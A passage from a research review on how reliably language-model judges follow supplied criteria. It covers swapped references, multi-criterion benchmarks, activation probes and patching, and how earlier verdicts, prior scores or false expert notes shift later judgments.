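Despite these deficits, the judges mostly follow the descriptions. A judge that ignored them and kept giving the same number would agree with itself after conversion only when it gave a 3. Even GPT-4o-mini agreed exactly in 65% of cases on SummEval. Exact agreement is also a strict measure, because it treats a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. When Kim and colleagues averaged the scores from the two scales, correlation with human ratings of individual responses rose slightly in 13 of 14 comparisons, which suggests that the averaging removed some error.

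### Changing the response

Chen and colleagues instead kept the criterion fixed and changed the response, editing scientific claims to see whether judges notice overreach. *S* is the share of irrelevant edits that leave a judge's verdict unchanged, and *R* is the share of relevant edits that change it. Across seven judges, *S* averaged 0.945 and *R* averaged 0.319, but individual judges varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive, with an *S* of 0.917 and an *R* of 0.561. Llama 4 Scout was steadier, with an *S* of 0.979, but changed its verdict after only 9.3% of the relevant edits.

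The two measures trade off against each other. The researchers turned the judges' grades into verdicts with a cut-off that kept *S* at 0.90 or above, and a looser cut-off would have given a higher *R*. Some judges used only a few distinct grades, so a small change in a claim may not have changed the grade. An *R* of 0.319 is best read as how much the judges detect under a strict limit on false alarms.

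Chen and colleagues divide the relevant edits into those that widen what a claim covers, such as extending a result from one river basin to all basins, and those that make it more certain, such as removing "may". The judges were better at noticing wider coverage, with an average *R* of 0.383, compared with 0.262 for greater certainty. All seven judges showed this difference, although for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.003. Changing a quantifier, for instance from "some" to "all", was among the easiest edits to detect (*R* = 0.445), and removing a hedge was the hardest (*R* = 0.210).

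Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" in a policy also had little effect on most of the safety judges. Like hedges, these verbs express how firmly something holds, and judges may generally ignore such words. The two studies differ too much to establish this, because human annotators had confirmed that the edits to the claims required a different verdict, while a softer verb in a policy may not require one.

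A judge that fails to penalize the edit may not have detected that the word "may" was removed, or it may have detected the change and still accepted the claim. Asking it which version makes the stronger claim would help to separate these cases, as asking which reply names a crisis line does in DistressBench.

### When the criterion contradicts the model

A criterion can also be a reference answer. Judges that grade answers to factual questions are often given one in their instructions, and a response is correct if it matches. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with a wrong answer and left the grading task unchanged. If the question asks for a goalkeeper and the reference is now "Paris", the judge should accept "Paris" and reject the goalkeeper's name.

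For each question, the researchers had one response that matched the true answer and one that matched the swapped answer. In these tests, the swapped answer was of the same type as the original, such as a different person if the original was a person. The table shows how often five of the thirteen judges graded these responses correctly according to the reference.

| Judge | General questions, original | General questions, swapped | Science questions, original | Science questions, swapped |
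|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 59.3% | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 64.2% | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.5% | 69.7% | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 98.7% | 91.5% | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every response would score 50%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 36.2% on the science questions, so besides refusing to accept false answers, it must have accepted at least 28% of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

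Almost all of the judges scored above 90% with the original references, so they could do the task. Lee and colleagues also took cases where the judge disagreed with the original reference and swapped in the answer the judge believed. The drop in accuracy nearly disappeared. With other swapped references, accuracy fell more when the reference was a famous person than an obscure one, and less for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. These results are strong evidence that the judges were grading by their own knowledge, not just reacting badly to an unusual prompt.

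GPT-5 lost between 0.4 and 12.2 percentage points across all the tests, and less than 3 in the ones shown above, so *Judging Against the Reference* overstates the problem for GPT-5 when it claims that all the judges dropped substantially. GPT-5's largest drop came when the new reference was a different type of thing, such as "Paris" in answer to a question about a person. Many human graders would suspect a misprint in that case, and it isn't obvious that they should accept "Paris" without asking. A judge that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" cannot report that the reference looks wrong.

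A more direct instruction helped only partly, reducing GPT-4o's drop on the general questions from 37.3 points to 22.5. Asking it to reason step by step increased its drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 66.2, apparently because the reasoning left more room for its own beliefs. Lee and colleagues tested these prompts only on GPT-4o. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did far better than the ordinary version, so training a model to reason may have a different effect from prompting an ordinary model to reason.

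Trained preferences seem to interfere in a similar but weaker way. In the LMArena test, accuracy fell by 6.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the criteria favored the response that the original user had rejected. The paper's explanation is that training instills majority preferences. Another possibility is that rejected responses have fewer distinctive merits, so GPT-4o wrote vaguer criteria for them.

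Another experiment counts against that alternative. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to choose by the supplied criteria raised its accuracy from 86.2% to 97.0% when the criteria favored the preferred response, and from 78.6% to 97.5% when they favored the rejected one. The criteria must therefore have contained enough information to pick the right response in both cases. GPT-4o also wrote the training criteria, so Qwen3-4B may have learned patterns in how GPT-4o writes criteria and could do less well with criteria from real users.

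### Several criteria at once

Following one criterion is easier than following several that favor different responses. In *Multi-Crit*, the benchmark with image prompts, the judge chooses the better of the same two responses on each of several criteria, such as completeness and freedom from factual errors. A judge that picks the response it prefers overall every time will get at least one criterion wrong whenever the criteria favor different responses.

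The benchmark therefore measures more than accuracy on single criteria. Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts for which the judge gets every criterion right. Trade-off sensitivity is the share of prompts with conflicting criteria for which the judge picks different responses on at least one conflicting pair, even if it picks the wrong ones. The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicting pairs for which the judge gets both criteria right. If Response A is more complete and Response B is more accurate, a judgment that says the reverse counts toward trade-off sensitivity but not toward the conflict matching rate.

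The strongest judges, such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models, reached a pluralistic accuracy of 32.78% on open-ended tasks and 53.17% on reasoning tasks. These scores sound worse than they are, because a judge must get every criterion for a prompt right, and prompts have between three and four criteria on average. If errors were independent, the scores would correspond to roughly 72% and 83% accuracy on individual criteria. Guessing would give a pluralistic accuracy of about 10%. The researchers had also removed pairs on which three strong judges agreed about the better response, which left the harder ones. Human annotators agreed well on the remaining judgments, with an average kappa of 0.718 for open-ended tasks and 0.805 for reasoning.

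Models fine-tuned as judges on a single overall preference label per pair improved mainly at checking whether a response matched the image. They barely improved on the other criteria, perhaps because a single label teaches a judge which response people prefer but not why. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B instead learned from pairs in which the right answer changed with the criteria.

Judges were also less accurate in the LMArena test when the criteria did not all favor the same response. The researchers replaced some of the criteria favoring the rejected response with ones favoring the other response, but kept most of the original set so that the right answer stayed the same. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 72.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 83.3% to 63.8%. The right answer here depends on counting every criterion equally. A judge that gave one criterion more weight would be wrong by this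 measure, but not necessarily unreasonable, as in Pan and colleagues' campus example.

### Why the results differ

Model size explains part of the difference. On LMArena criteria that favored the rejected response, accuracy was 54.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 78.6% for the 4-billion model. Accuracy rose more slowly and unevenly in larger models, reaching 85.2% at 32 billion. Very small judges probably fail because they don't understand the criterion or can't tell which response meets it. That would also explain most of the poor results with Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench.

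Size helps much less with conflicts and irrelevant changes. Swapped references caused a larger drop for Qwen2.5-32B than for Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps because the larger model could already answer more of the questions correctly. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B was more sensitive to renumbered scales than Qwen3.5-27B on four of five benchmarks. This is weaker evidence about size than the parameter counts suggest, because the larger model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token.

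Criteria also differ in how much they leave to the judge. On SummEval, renumbering affected six of the seven judges least on consistency (whether the claims in a summary follow from the article) and most on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a criterion is more robust when the judge can check it against a text, because otherwise the judge has to decide what counts as good, and the number on the scale can influence that decision. The exception was GPT-5.4, which had its largest deficit on consistency.

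Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Whether an answer matches a reference is among the easiest criteria to check, yet on the science questions GPT-4o got about half of these cases wrong when the reference was false and contradicted the model's knowledge. It made almost no mistakes when the reference was true. For a judge of that generation, a conflict with its own knowledge mattered more than how easy the criterion was to apply.

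GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than most of the older or smaller models in their respective tests. Both can reason before they answer, and the comparison between the two versions of Qwen3-30B suggests that this helps. But the LMArena test included neither model, and the swapped-reference test did not include GPT-5.6 Sol. It is therefore unclear how well the leading judges of late 2026 follow a criterion that favors a different response from the one they would otherwise choose. This matters most when a clinician's rubric conflicts with the model's own standard for a good reply.

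## Is the criterion represented inside the model when the verdict ignores it?

The model sometimes represents the criterion, at least in part. On some benchmarks, researchers can tell from a judge's internal activations which response is better, even when the judge picks the worse one. But nobody has yet shown that the judge identified the better response and then disregarded it.

### Reading activations and changing them

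A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word), and its answer comes from the activations at the last token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. To look for the travel-cost criterion from the campus example, an experimenter would record the activations **h** for many responses, label each response by whether it mentions the cost, and fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

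Pr(mentions the cost) ≈ σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where σ is the logistic function, as in the regression on judges' attribute comparisons. The model itself stays the same. If the probe also works on new responses, the activations contain enough information to tell which ones mention the cost.

A model may represent a criterion without using it. To find out, the experimenter has to change the model's activations and observe the output. Patching copies in activations from a run on a different text, ablation removes a component or a pattern, and steering adds a pattern. If removing the activation pattern that represents cost makes the model less likely to choose responses that mention cost, the pattern influences its choices. The experimenter also has to remove random components for comparison, because damage to almost any part of a model can change its output.

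Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims: that information is recoverable from the activations, that certain components influence the verdict, and that the judge used that information to reach its verdict. They give evidence for the first two and leave the third open. Showing that a layer influences the verdict doesn't establish the third claim, because the same layer also encodes the length of the responses, their order and much else.

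### When a probe beats the verdict

*Opening LLM Judges* covers 64 open-weight evaluators, including models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which now have successors. The main comparison uses 50 of them as judges on eight sets of response pairs with human labels. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which response follows an instruction, the worse response looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts matched the human label only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the responses. Probes trained on the same judges' activations matched it 84.6% of the time.

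The table gives average accuracy in percent. The "length alone" column is for a classifier that uses only the length of the responses.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
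| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

The probe's advantage is largest where length predicts the label best, so it may have learned little more than whether shorter or longer responses tend to be preferred. On LLMBar, always choosing the shorter response would give 79.9% accuracy. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. Its accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. On pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%. About half of the original 39-point advantage therefore remains, although an unmeasured surface feature could still account for part of it.

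On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the advantage disappears and the probe is barely better than guessing, so many wrong verdicts there may come from judges that can't tell which response is better. A misleading length, by contrast, can cause a wrong verdict while leaving other information about the responses intact.

The probe's advantage also disappeared when judges scored one response at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, since there is no second response whose length or position could mislead the judge. But in these two tests, on benchmarks in Indian languages with 80 human scores each, the judges' scores had almost no correlation with the human ones (−0.006 and 0.013). The probe did no better, at 0.017 and −0.053. It seems more likely that neither the scores nor the activations were informative on this task than that the judges' scores already reflected everything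 the judges represented.

### What changes the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened on 41 of the judges. They ran each judge on a pair with the responses swapped, then copied the activations from one layer into a run with the original order. In the median judge, copying first changed the verdict at a layer 58% of the way through the model, but the verdict could not be read directly from the activations until about 91%. These depths are approximate because they tested ten depths on only 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

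Biases also have identifiable internal sources. Removing a few attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a pattern associated with length eliminated the preference for longer responses but left agreement with human labels unchanged. If length had merely outweighed the judges' preference for the better response, removing the length bias should have raised agreement, at least on pairs where length was misleading. This suggests that removing a bias does not by itself make a judge use the information that a probe can recover.

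Some information may get lost when the model converts a judgment into the requested answer format. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which gave either a rating from 1 to 5 or a label such as "yes" or "no". In each model, the two formats shared a small set of components, and removing these made the ratings collapse.

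To test whether the shared components carry the judgment, Feldhus and colleagues recorded their activations while the model gave a high rating, then copied them into a run where it would have answered "no". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to "yes" or its equivalent in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. Across all 24 combinations of model and task, however, it worked at least 90% of the time in only 6 and less than 10% of the time in 11. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to fragile components that produce the final label, but acknowledge that the supposedly shared judgment may itself be specific to the format in those cases.

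### Separate criteria, one score

A probe for the better response doesn't show whether a model represents individual criteria. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for representations of individual criteria in 25 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models had up to 10 billion parameters and scored answers from a Taiwanese English exam, whose rubric includes grammar, vocabulary, cohesion and the relevance of the argument.

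Llama 3.3 rewrote good answers to make them worse on one criterion at a time. Two trained raters independently identified the intended criterion in all 104 rewrites. For each criterion, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the rewrites from those for the originals. The result was a direction, meaning a pattern of activations associated with doing well on that criterion. Different criteria had partly distinct directions in the two longer writing tasks, but not in the short-answer task.

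Huang and colleagues then added these directions while the models scored the rewrites. If the models applied each criterion separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of an answer with bad grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction would. The matching direction did raise scores more, but only by 0.0074 points on average, less than 2% of its total effect. The difference was about as small in the seven models that agreed best with human raters.

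This is weaker evidence against separate criteria than it may seem, because the models gave only one overall score. Better vocabulary can reasonably raise that score even when the answer's main problem is grammar. Separate scores for grammar and vocabulary would test this better.

The direction for relevance of the argument was clearly distinct from the one for grammar, but adding it had no detectable effect on the score (−0.083 points, 95% confidence interval −0.195 to 0.024). We would expect this if a model represented a criterion without using it. However, the direction is based on only 12 pairs of essays and may have missed whatever the models use to judge an argument. The models were also poor scorers, with a median correlation of 0.41 with human scores.

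### Knowing which standard applies

A model may also represent which kind of standard applies without having a separate mechanism for judging by it. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this with judgments of conduct, not of responses. They used 227 pairs of short phrases and 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

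In most pairs, one phrase is better by a single standard. For example, comforting a crying child is morally better than mocking one, and greeting the host at a party is better etiquette than avoiding them. Other pairs concern prudence, aesthetics or the quality of evidence, and 40 describe things without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories confirmed them.

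Each prompt gave the models five example sentences, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of" for them to complete. Among the words for the five standards, the models gave the highest probability to the word for the annotators' standard on 81% to 92% of the prompts, depending on the model. Random guessing would pick that word 20% of the time.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads behind the good-or-bad judgment. They ran a model on the worse phrase, copied in one head's output from a run on the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved towards words such as "right" and "acceptable". They selected ten heads in each model using an earlier set of moral pairs. If those heads were specific to morality, they should account for a larger share of the total effect on new moral pairs than on pairs about etiquette, prudence, aesthetics or evidence. Their share on moral pairs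 was the same as on the other pairs when the prompt contained the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00) and slightly smaller when it didn't (0.90).

| Pairs | Preference lost without the ten heads, prompt with "morally" | Prompt without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 23% | 18% |
| Other standards | 28% | 21% |

These are medians across the models. Removing ten random heads reduced the preference by only about 1%. The selected heads clearly matter, but most of the preference remains without them, so other components could still treat the standards differently.

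In the same study, a classifier could tell which standard applied with 83% accuracy from the output of the ten heads, and it did equally well with ten random heads. But the ten heads' share of the effect was about the same for every standard, so this information made little difference to what they did.

The models make some use of this information. In the eight smallest models, Liga and colleagues removed or replaced a direction associated with moral words. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2% to 11% and affected other judgments less or not at all.

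Earlier components may apply the relevant standard, with the shared heads only passing on which phrase is better, so sharing components between standards isn't a mistake. Each pair tests only one standard, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an option is polite but dishonest. The results are less clear for choices between two options, the format closest to a pairwise comparison. In that format, removing the ten heads had more effect than removing any random set in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for the other pairs.

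### Has the probe learned the task itself?

The main objection to probing is that activations contain so much information about a text that a probe can learn to make a judgment the model never made. In the campus example, the activations might encode that a response contains the word "free", and the probe could learn from its labels that this word signals a mention of cost. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its probes on GPT-4o's verdicts on individual criteria, so a probe that succeeds may have learned to apply GPT-4o's standard to the small model's representation of the text.

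A common check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did. Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict human scores and compared them with 1,000 shuffles. Their probes beat chance in all 25 models on full essays but in only 9 on short answers. Shuffling shows that a probe's accuracy isn't due to chance or memorised examples. It doesn't answer the objection that the probe learned the task itself, because such a probe would also fail on random labels.

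A very simple probe is more convincing because it has less capacity to learn a task. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested one that uses only the verdict the model's own output stage would give after each layer. It learns 41 numbers for a judge with 40 layers. It reached 75.8% on LLMBar, and 61.0% after they removed the influence of surface features. Feldhus and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by relying on interventions. They also found a direction for the judgment without training on human labels, and ratings read from it were usually almost as accurate as those from a trained probe.

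Liga and colleagues trained a probe on their main pairs, then tested it without retraining on 23 sets of near-identical phrases, such as failing to fasten your child's seatbelt and failing to fasten your own. It picked out the moral case 90% of the time, so it wasn't just recognising topics.

The probes for the better response do much worse on this test. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points on RewardBench 2. When probes were trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth, they beat the verdict in only one of eight cases. The probes seem to learn much that is specific to one benchmark, which supports the objection.

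Signals that predict a judge's failures transfer better to new benchmarks. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used probes on activations from before the verdict to predict whether swapping the order of the responses would change it. The probes worked for four judges and transferred from JudgeBench to MT-Bench without adaptation. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), directions associated with scoring bias predicted judge failures on three new benchmarks with an AUC of 0.82. Neither result shows that the judge represented the correct answer.

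Models in DistressBench recognised an expert's criterion and then chose the response it didn't favour, but none of these studies looked for the criterion inside a model that did this. An experimenter could train a probe on a model's activations while it identifies which reply names a crisis line, then apply the probe while the model chooses the better reply. If the probe still worked but removing the pattern it had found left the choice unchanged, that would be good evidence that the model represents the criterion without using it. Only the developers of closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 have the access needed to run this test on them.

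## Do earlier verdicts pull later judgments towards them?

An earlier verdict on the same item usually pulls a later judgment towards it, and so does a recorded verdict on a near-copy of the item. Verdicts on other items also affect later judgments, but often push them in the opposite direction. Verdict drift is the movement of a judgment towards a verdict already in the context while the judged text stays the same. An earlier verdict can be evidence about the item, so drift isn't always a mistake.

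Judges see earlier verdicts in ordinary use. Developers may send many items through one conversation to save tokens, a revision system may keep the last score in the prompt, and a model that handles refund requests may look up how similar requests were decided.

### Verdicts on other items

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) kept the judged item fixed and changed the conversation before it. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all since replaced), answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, such as whether code was ready for production. Temkit presented each of the 63 test items either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 scripted turns in which the model appeared to have judged other items. The scripted answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

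The bias score for an item is

BS = P(*r* | history) − P(*r* | fresh conversation),

where *r* is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two. If a model rejects an item in 8 of 10 fresh conversations but only 6 of 10 after a mostly-"no" history, the score is −0.2, and the model has moved away from the history.

| Earlier answers | Average bias score | Change in "yes" answers |
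|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Temkit describes the overall result as a pull towards the prevailing answer and a general shift towards "no", but the formula implies a shift towards "yes" after all three histories. Two other results agree with the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments every time in a fresh conversation and accepted them every time after a mostly-"no" history. Its average probability of answering "yes" about code was 0.13 in a fresh conversation and higher after both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories.

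Having a history therefore made the models more lenient, and a mostly-"no" history did so more than a mostly-"yes" one. The 6-point difference looks like a contrast effect, in which an item seems better after a series of bad ones. Temkit correctly reports that negative histories had the stronger effect. Ignoring direction, the average shift per item was 16.9 points after mostly-"no" histories and 11.1 after mostly-"yes" ones, a ratio of 1.52. Because the ratio ignores direction, it isn't evidence of a pull towards "no".

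The overall effect was small: Cohen's *d* (the average shift divided by its standard deviation) was −0.17. Still, a model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of comparisons, ranging from 6.4% for meals to 29.3% for code. About 7% of replies contained no clear yes or no, and if all of these had counted against the finding, *d* would shrink to −0.03.

Items on which a model was already unsure moved most. Temkit measured uncertainty by the entropy of the answers in fresh conversations,

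*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of "yes" answers. Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.72 when they split 8 to 2 and 1 when they split evenly. Where it was 0, *d* was −0.15. Where it was above 0.72, *d* was −0.36.

Five earlier turns had about as much effect as fifty, and in a test on two small models, the position of five one-sided turns in the conversation made no difference. The content of the earlier turns mattered more. When Temkit replaced fifty evaluations with factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, the shift on code fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

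The shift was about half as large for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 (*d* = −0.17) as for GPT-4.1 Nano (−0.34). The paper calls Qwen3 4B's positive average (+0.19) contrarian, but by the formula, this is the model that tended either to follow the history or to answer "no" more often after any history.

The histories may have improved some verdicts. Models moved towards the history by 5.5 points when it matched the right answer to an item, and away from it by 11.6 points when it did not, so both shifts were towards the answer that Temkit had coded as right. However, Temkit coded all the borderline items "yes" for convenience, so more lenient models would look more accurate on those items in any case.

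### Recorded outcomes and the facts behind them

The scripted answers in *AMEL* were accurate, so a history of rejections was also a history of bad items. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the verdicts and the items separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. The models decided requests such as refunds and insurance claims under a written policy, with three past cases in the prompt. The main test used 65 requests under paraphrases of nine real policies. All 65 were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had both approved and denied each one across four trial decisions.

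In one request, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed an advertised feature. The policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion. The three past cases were copies of this request with a few details changed. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when all three cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

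To test the effect of the facts, the researchers wrote two sets of near-copies of each request, one deserving approval under the policy and the other denial. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates for the original requests. Without past cases, the rate was 55.1%.

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
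| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the decisions recorded for earlier cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by an average of 41.7 points. The facts of those cases had the opposite effect when no decisions were shown, as DeepSeek approved 26.2 points less often alongside cases that deserved approval. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the recorded decisions raised approval by 32.7 points and the facts lowered it by 21.0. Recorded decisions also shifted Claude Haiku 5.5's judgments by 30.9 points in a test with invented policies.

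A request with three hours of play may simply look weaker next to three customers who had played for under two hours. That could be a useful correction if the comparison revealed a decisive flaw, but then it should mainly affect requests that people would deny. Yao and colleagues had three annotators judge 40 of the requests using only the policy. The other customers' facts lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests that the annotators approved and by 23.3 on those they denied, so the effect isn't just a correction. Both intervals are wide, roughly 15 to 20 points either way.

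Recorded decisions matter much less when the past cases are not near-copies of the request being judged. When they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, switching the decisions moved approval by only 9.0 points, while the facts of the cases still lowered it by 22.3. If the two effects add up, accurately recorded cases about other requests should move a verdict away from the recorded decisions by about 13 points. With near-copies of the request itself, the decisions outweigh the facts, and accurate records move approval towards the recorded decisions by about 15 points (44.1% compared with 28.7%).

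This would explain the direction of the contrast in *AMEL*, where the earlier items also differed from the one being judged. A smaller test by Yao and colleagues is closer to that design. DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases and then a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9.4 points less often after three approvals than after three denials, though the interval (−26.8 to 5.4) includes zero.

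### A prior score for the same item

An earlier verdict on the same item is more obviously relevant. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counts as acceptance. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be competent but not excellent. Each judge scored every text with three prompts: one with no history, one that mentioned the text was a revision, and one that added an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from below 4, so it carried no information about the text, but they didn't tell the judges this.

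The table compares the third condition with the first. All eight judges are old models.

| Judge | Change in score | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
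| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

For seven of the eight, the confidence interval for the change in score lies below zero, though two of these intervals barely exclude it. Scores fell by about 0.3 points for three of the four kinds of text but hardly changed for code reviews (−0.05 on average).

These drops could come from anchoring, where the judge moves towards the number it sees, or from a general tendency to mark down text that has already failed once. Anchoring alone should make a prior score of 3.9 lower the new score less than a prior score of 1 does. On one story, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision and to 4.36 when it also gave a prior score, but the size of the prior score made almost no difference. On one summary, each extra point of prior score raised the new score by 0.27, as anchoring would predict. Testing prior scores above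 the judge's own would help to separate the two explanations, since only anchoring should raise the new score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two instructions on GPT-4.1, one to analyse each criterion before scoring and the other to disregard prior scores and revision notes. They tested both on that summary and on 219 human-labelled messages from a compliance system. For the messages, they included a wrong label in the prompt as the earlier verdict.

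| Added instruction | Change in score, one summary | Change in accuracy, 219 messages | Correct verdicts changed to the wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | −7.8 points | 10.2% |
| Analyse each criterion first | −0.63 | −5.5 points | 13.4% |
| Disregard earlier verdicts | −0.46 | 0.0 points | 4.3% |

The warning helped with the messages. On the summary, it stopped the score from depending on the size of the prior score but didn't remove the overall drop. The step-by-step instruction made the drop on the summary larger, and whether it affected the messages is unclear. With only one summary and one judge, these results don't show which instruction works in general. Leaving the prior score out of the prompt avoids the problem.

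### When the judge can check for itself

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges rely less on someone else's verdict when they can inspect the work directly. The judges could run code, query databases and open files before deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task. They were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Both Claude models have successors.

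Each judge first assessed the work three times without a hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note contradicting that verdict. If the judge had passed the work, the note said a domain expert had reviewed it and was confident some requirements were unmet. If the judge had failed it, the expert had supposedly found that all requirements were met.

The false notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still gave the agent a failing verdict after reading the note.

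That 40% covers only harmful changes. The note always contradicted the first verdict, so when that verdict was wrong, the note was correct and deferring to it fixed the mistake. The overall effect of such a note on accuracy therefore depends partly on how often the first verdict was wrong. Brown and colleagues report that the remedies they tried reduced the harmful changes but also lost some of the corrections.

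In most of their harmful changes, the two Claude judges applied the standard correctly but did not act on the result. A second model compared each judge's work with and without the note. It found that in 67% of the harmful changes for Sonnet and 75% for Opus, the judge had investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then returned the verdict in the note.

The two Claude judges were also more likely to change a correct verdict in runs where they investigated for longer, while the two open-weight judges were less likely to. The correlations are weak (between −0.27 and +0.23), and hard cases may take longer to investigate and have verdicts that are easier to doubt. This isn't good evidence, then, that investigating makes a judge more suggestible.

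Brown and colleagues tested what gives a note its influence by having Sonnet 4.6 mark which types of error a failed attempt contained. Stating that an error was present had far more effect than asking the judge to check for it. Confident wording increased the effect, and notes attributed to a domain expert had more influence than those attributed to an earlier language-model judge. Naming a source without reporting any finding had about as much effect as neutral text of the same length. On four of the five datasets in the original pass-or-fail test, false reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did.

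### The model's own first answer

A model's earlier verdict gives it no new information if it made that verdict from the same text. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether seeing an earlier answer still affects the next one, using factual questions rather than judgments of responses. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received the question again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and could change its answer.

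The second prompt also described advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with the first answer, oppose it or give no answer. They calculated the tested model's confidence in each option from its output probabilities, rescaled to match how often the model was right.

Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and it received no advice. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21, although this gave it no new information about the city.

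This effect depended on whether the answer was presented as the model's own. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model of unknown accuracy, the model changed its answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. The model also didn't simply copy answers presented as its own. When the task was as easy as picking the even number, it usually rejected a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted.

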